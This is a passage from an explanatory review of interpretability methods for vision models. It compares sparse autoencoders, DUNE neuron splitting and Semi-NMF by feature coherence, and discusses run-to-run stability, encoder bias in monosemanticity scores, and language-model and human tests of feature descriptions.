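| Matching Pursuit autoencoder | 56.9 | 31.8 | 82.9 |
| DUNE | 64.9 | 34.1 | 84.3 |

Two of the autoencoders had less coherent features than the original neurons, so the type of autoencoder matters a great deal. DUNE, the researchers' own method, extends the neuron splitting of Hesse and colleagues to transformers instead of using an autoencoder, and it doesn't need class labels. The new units always add up to the original neuron, so accuracy stays the same, but several neurons may produce units for the same concept.

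The judges in this comparison were models, and they didn't always agree. Three vision-language models ranked Semi-NMF, an older method of breaking activations into parts, first out of twelve, although its coherence of 51.2 was well below DUNE's.

Autoencoders can also learn different features each time they are trained on the same activations. Bağcı and colleagues matched features between runs and found an average similarity of 87% for an autoencoder designed to be stable, and lower averages for the others. If a feature for red mushrooms appears in only one run, its high colour index may describe that autoencoder more than the network.

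The scores themselves depend on the encoder that judges similarity. As Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, point out, CLIP gives even unrelated images fairly similar embeddings. The average similarity of two images was 0.52 in CLIP and 0.07 in DINOv3, so the same features score higher when CLIP is the judge. They propose comparing images by the autoencoder's own features:

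similarity of two images = number of features active for both / number active for either

A feature's score is the average similarity of pairs of images that activate it. This score doesn't need an outside encoder, but it favours features for objects that appear in consistent surroundings. A feature that responds to anything red would probably score low, because a red car and a red mushroom share few other features. The MonoSemanticity score has a similar bias if its encoder represents objects more strongly than colours. Both scores might therefore make the red feature look polysemantic, although a colour index could identify it.

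Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, tested whether a description of a feature can predict its activations. One language model reads captions of image patches and the feature's activation for each patch, then describes what the feature responds to. A language model then uses this description to predict the activations for patches of other images, half of them chosen at random. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. The researchers validated the approach in a user study.

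They found that established measures, including the MonoSemanticity score, correlated neither with this score nor with each other. This is compatible with the agreement that Pach and colleagues found, because people in that study judged only whether the top-scoring images looked alike. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) describes a more demanding human test from earlier research, in which people see some images that activate a unit strongly and others that activate it weakly, then choose which of two new images activates it strongly.
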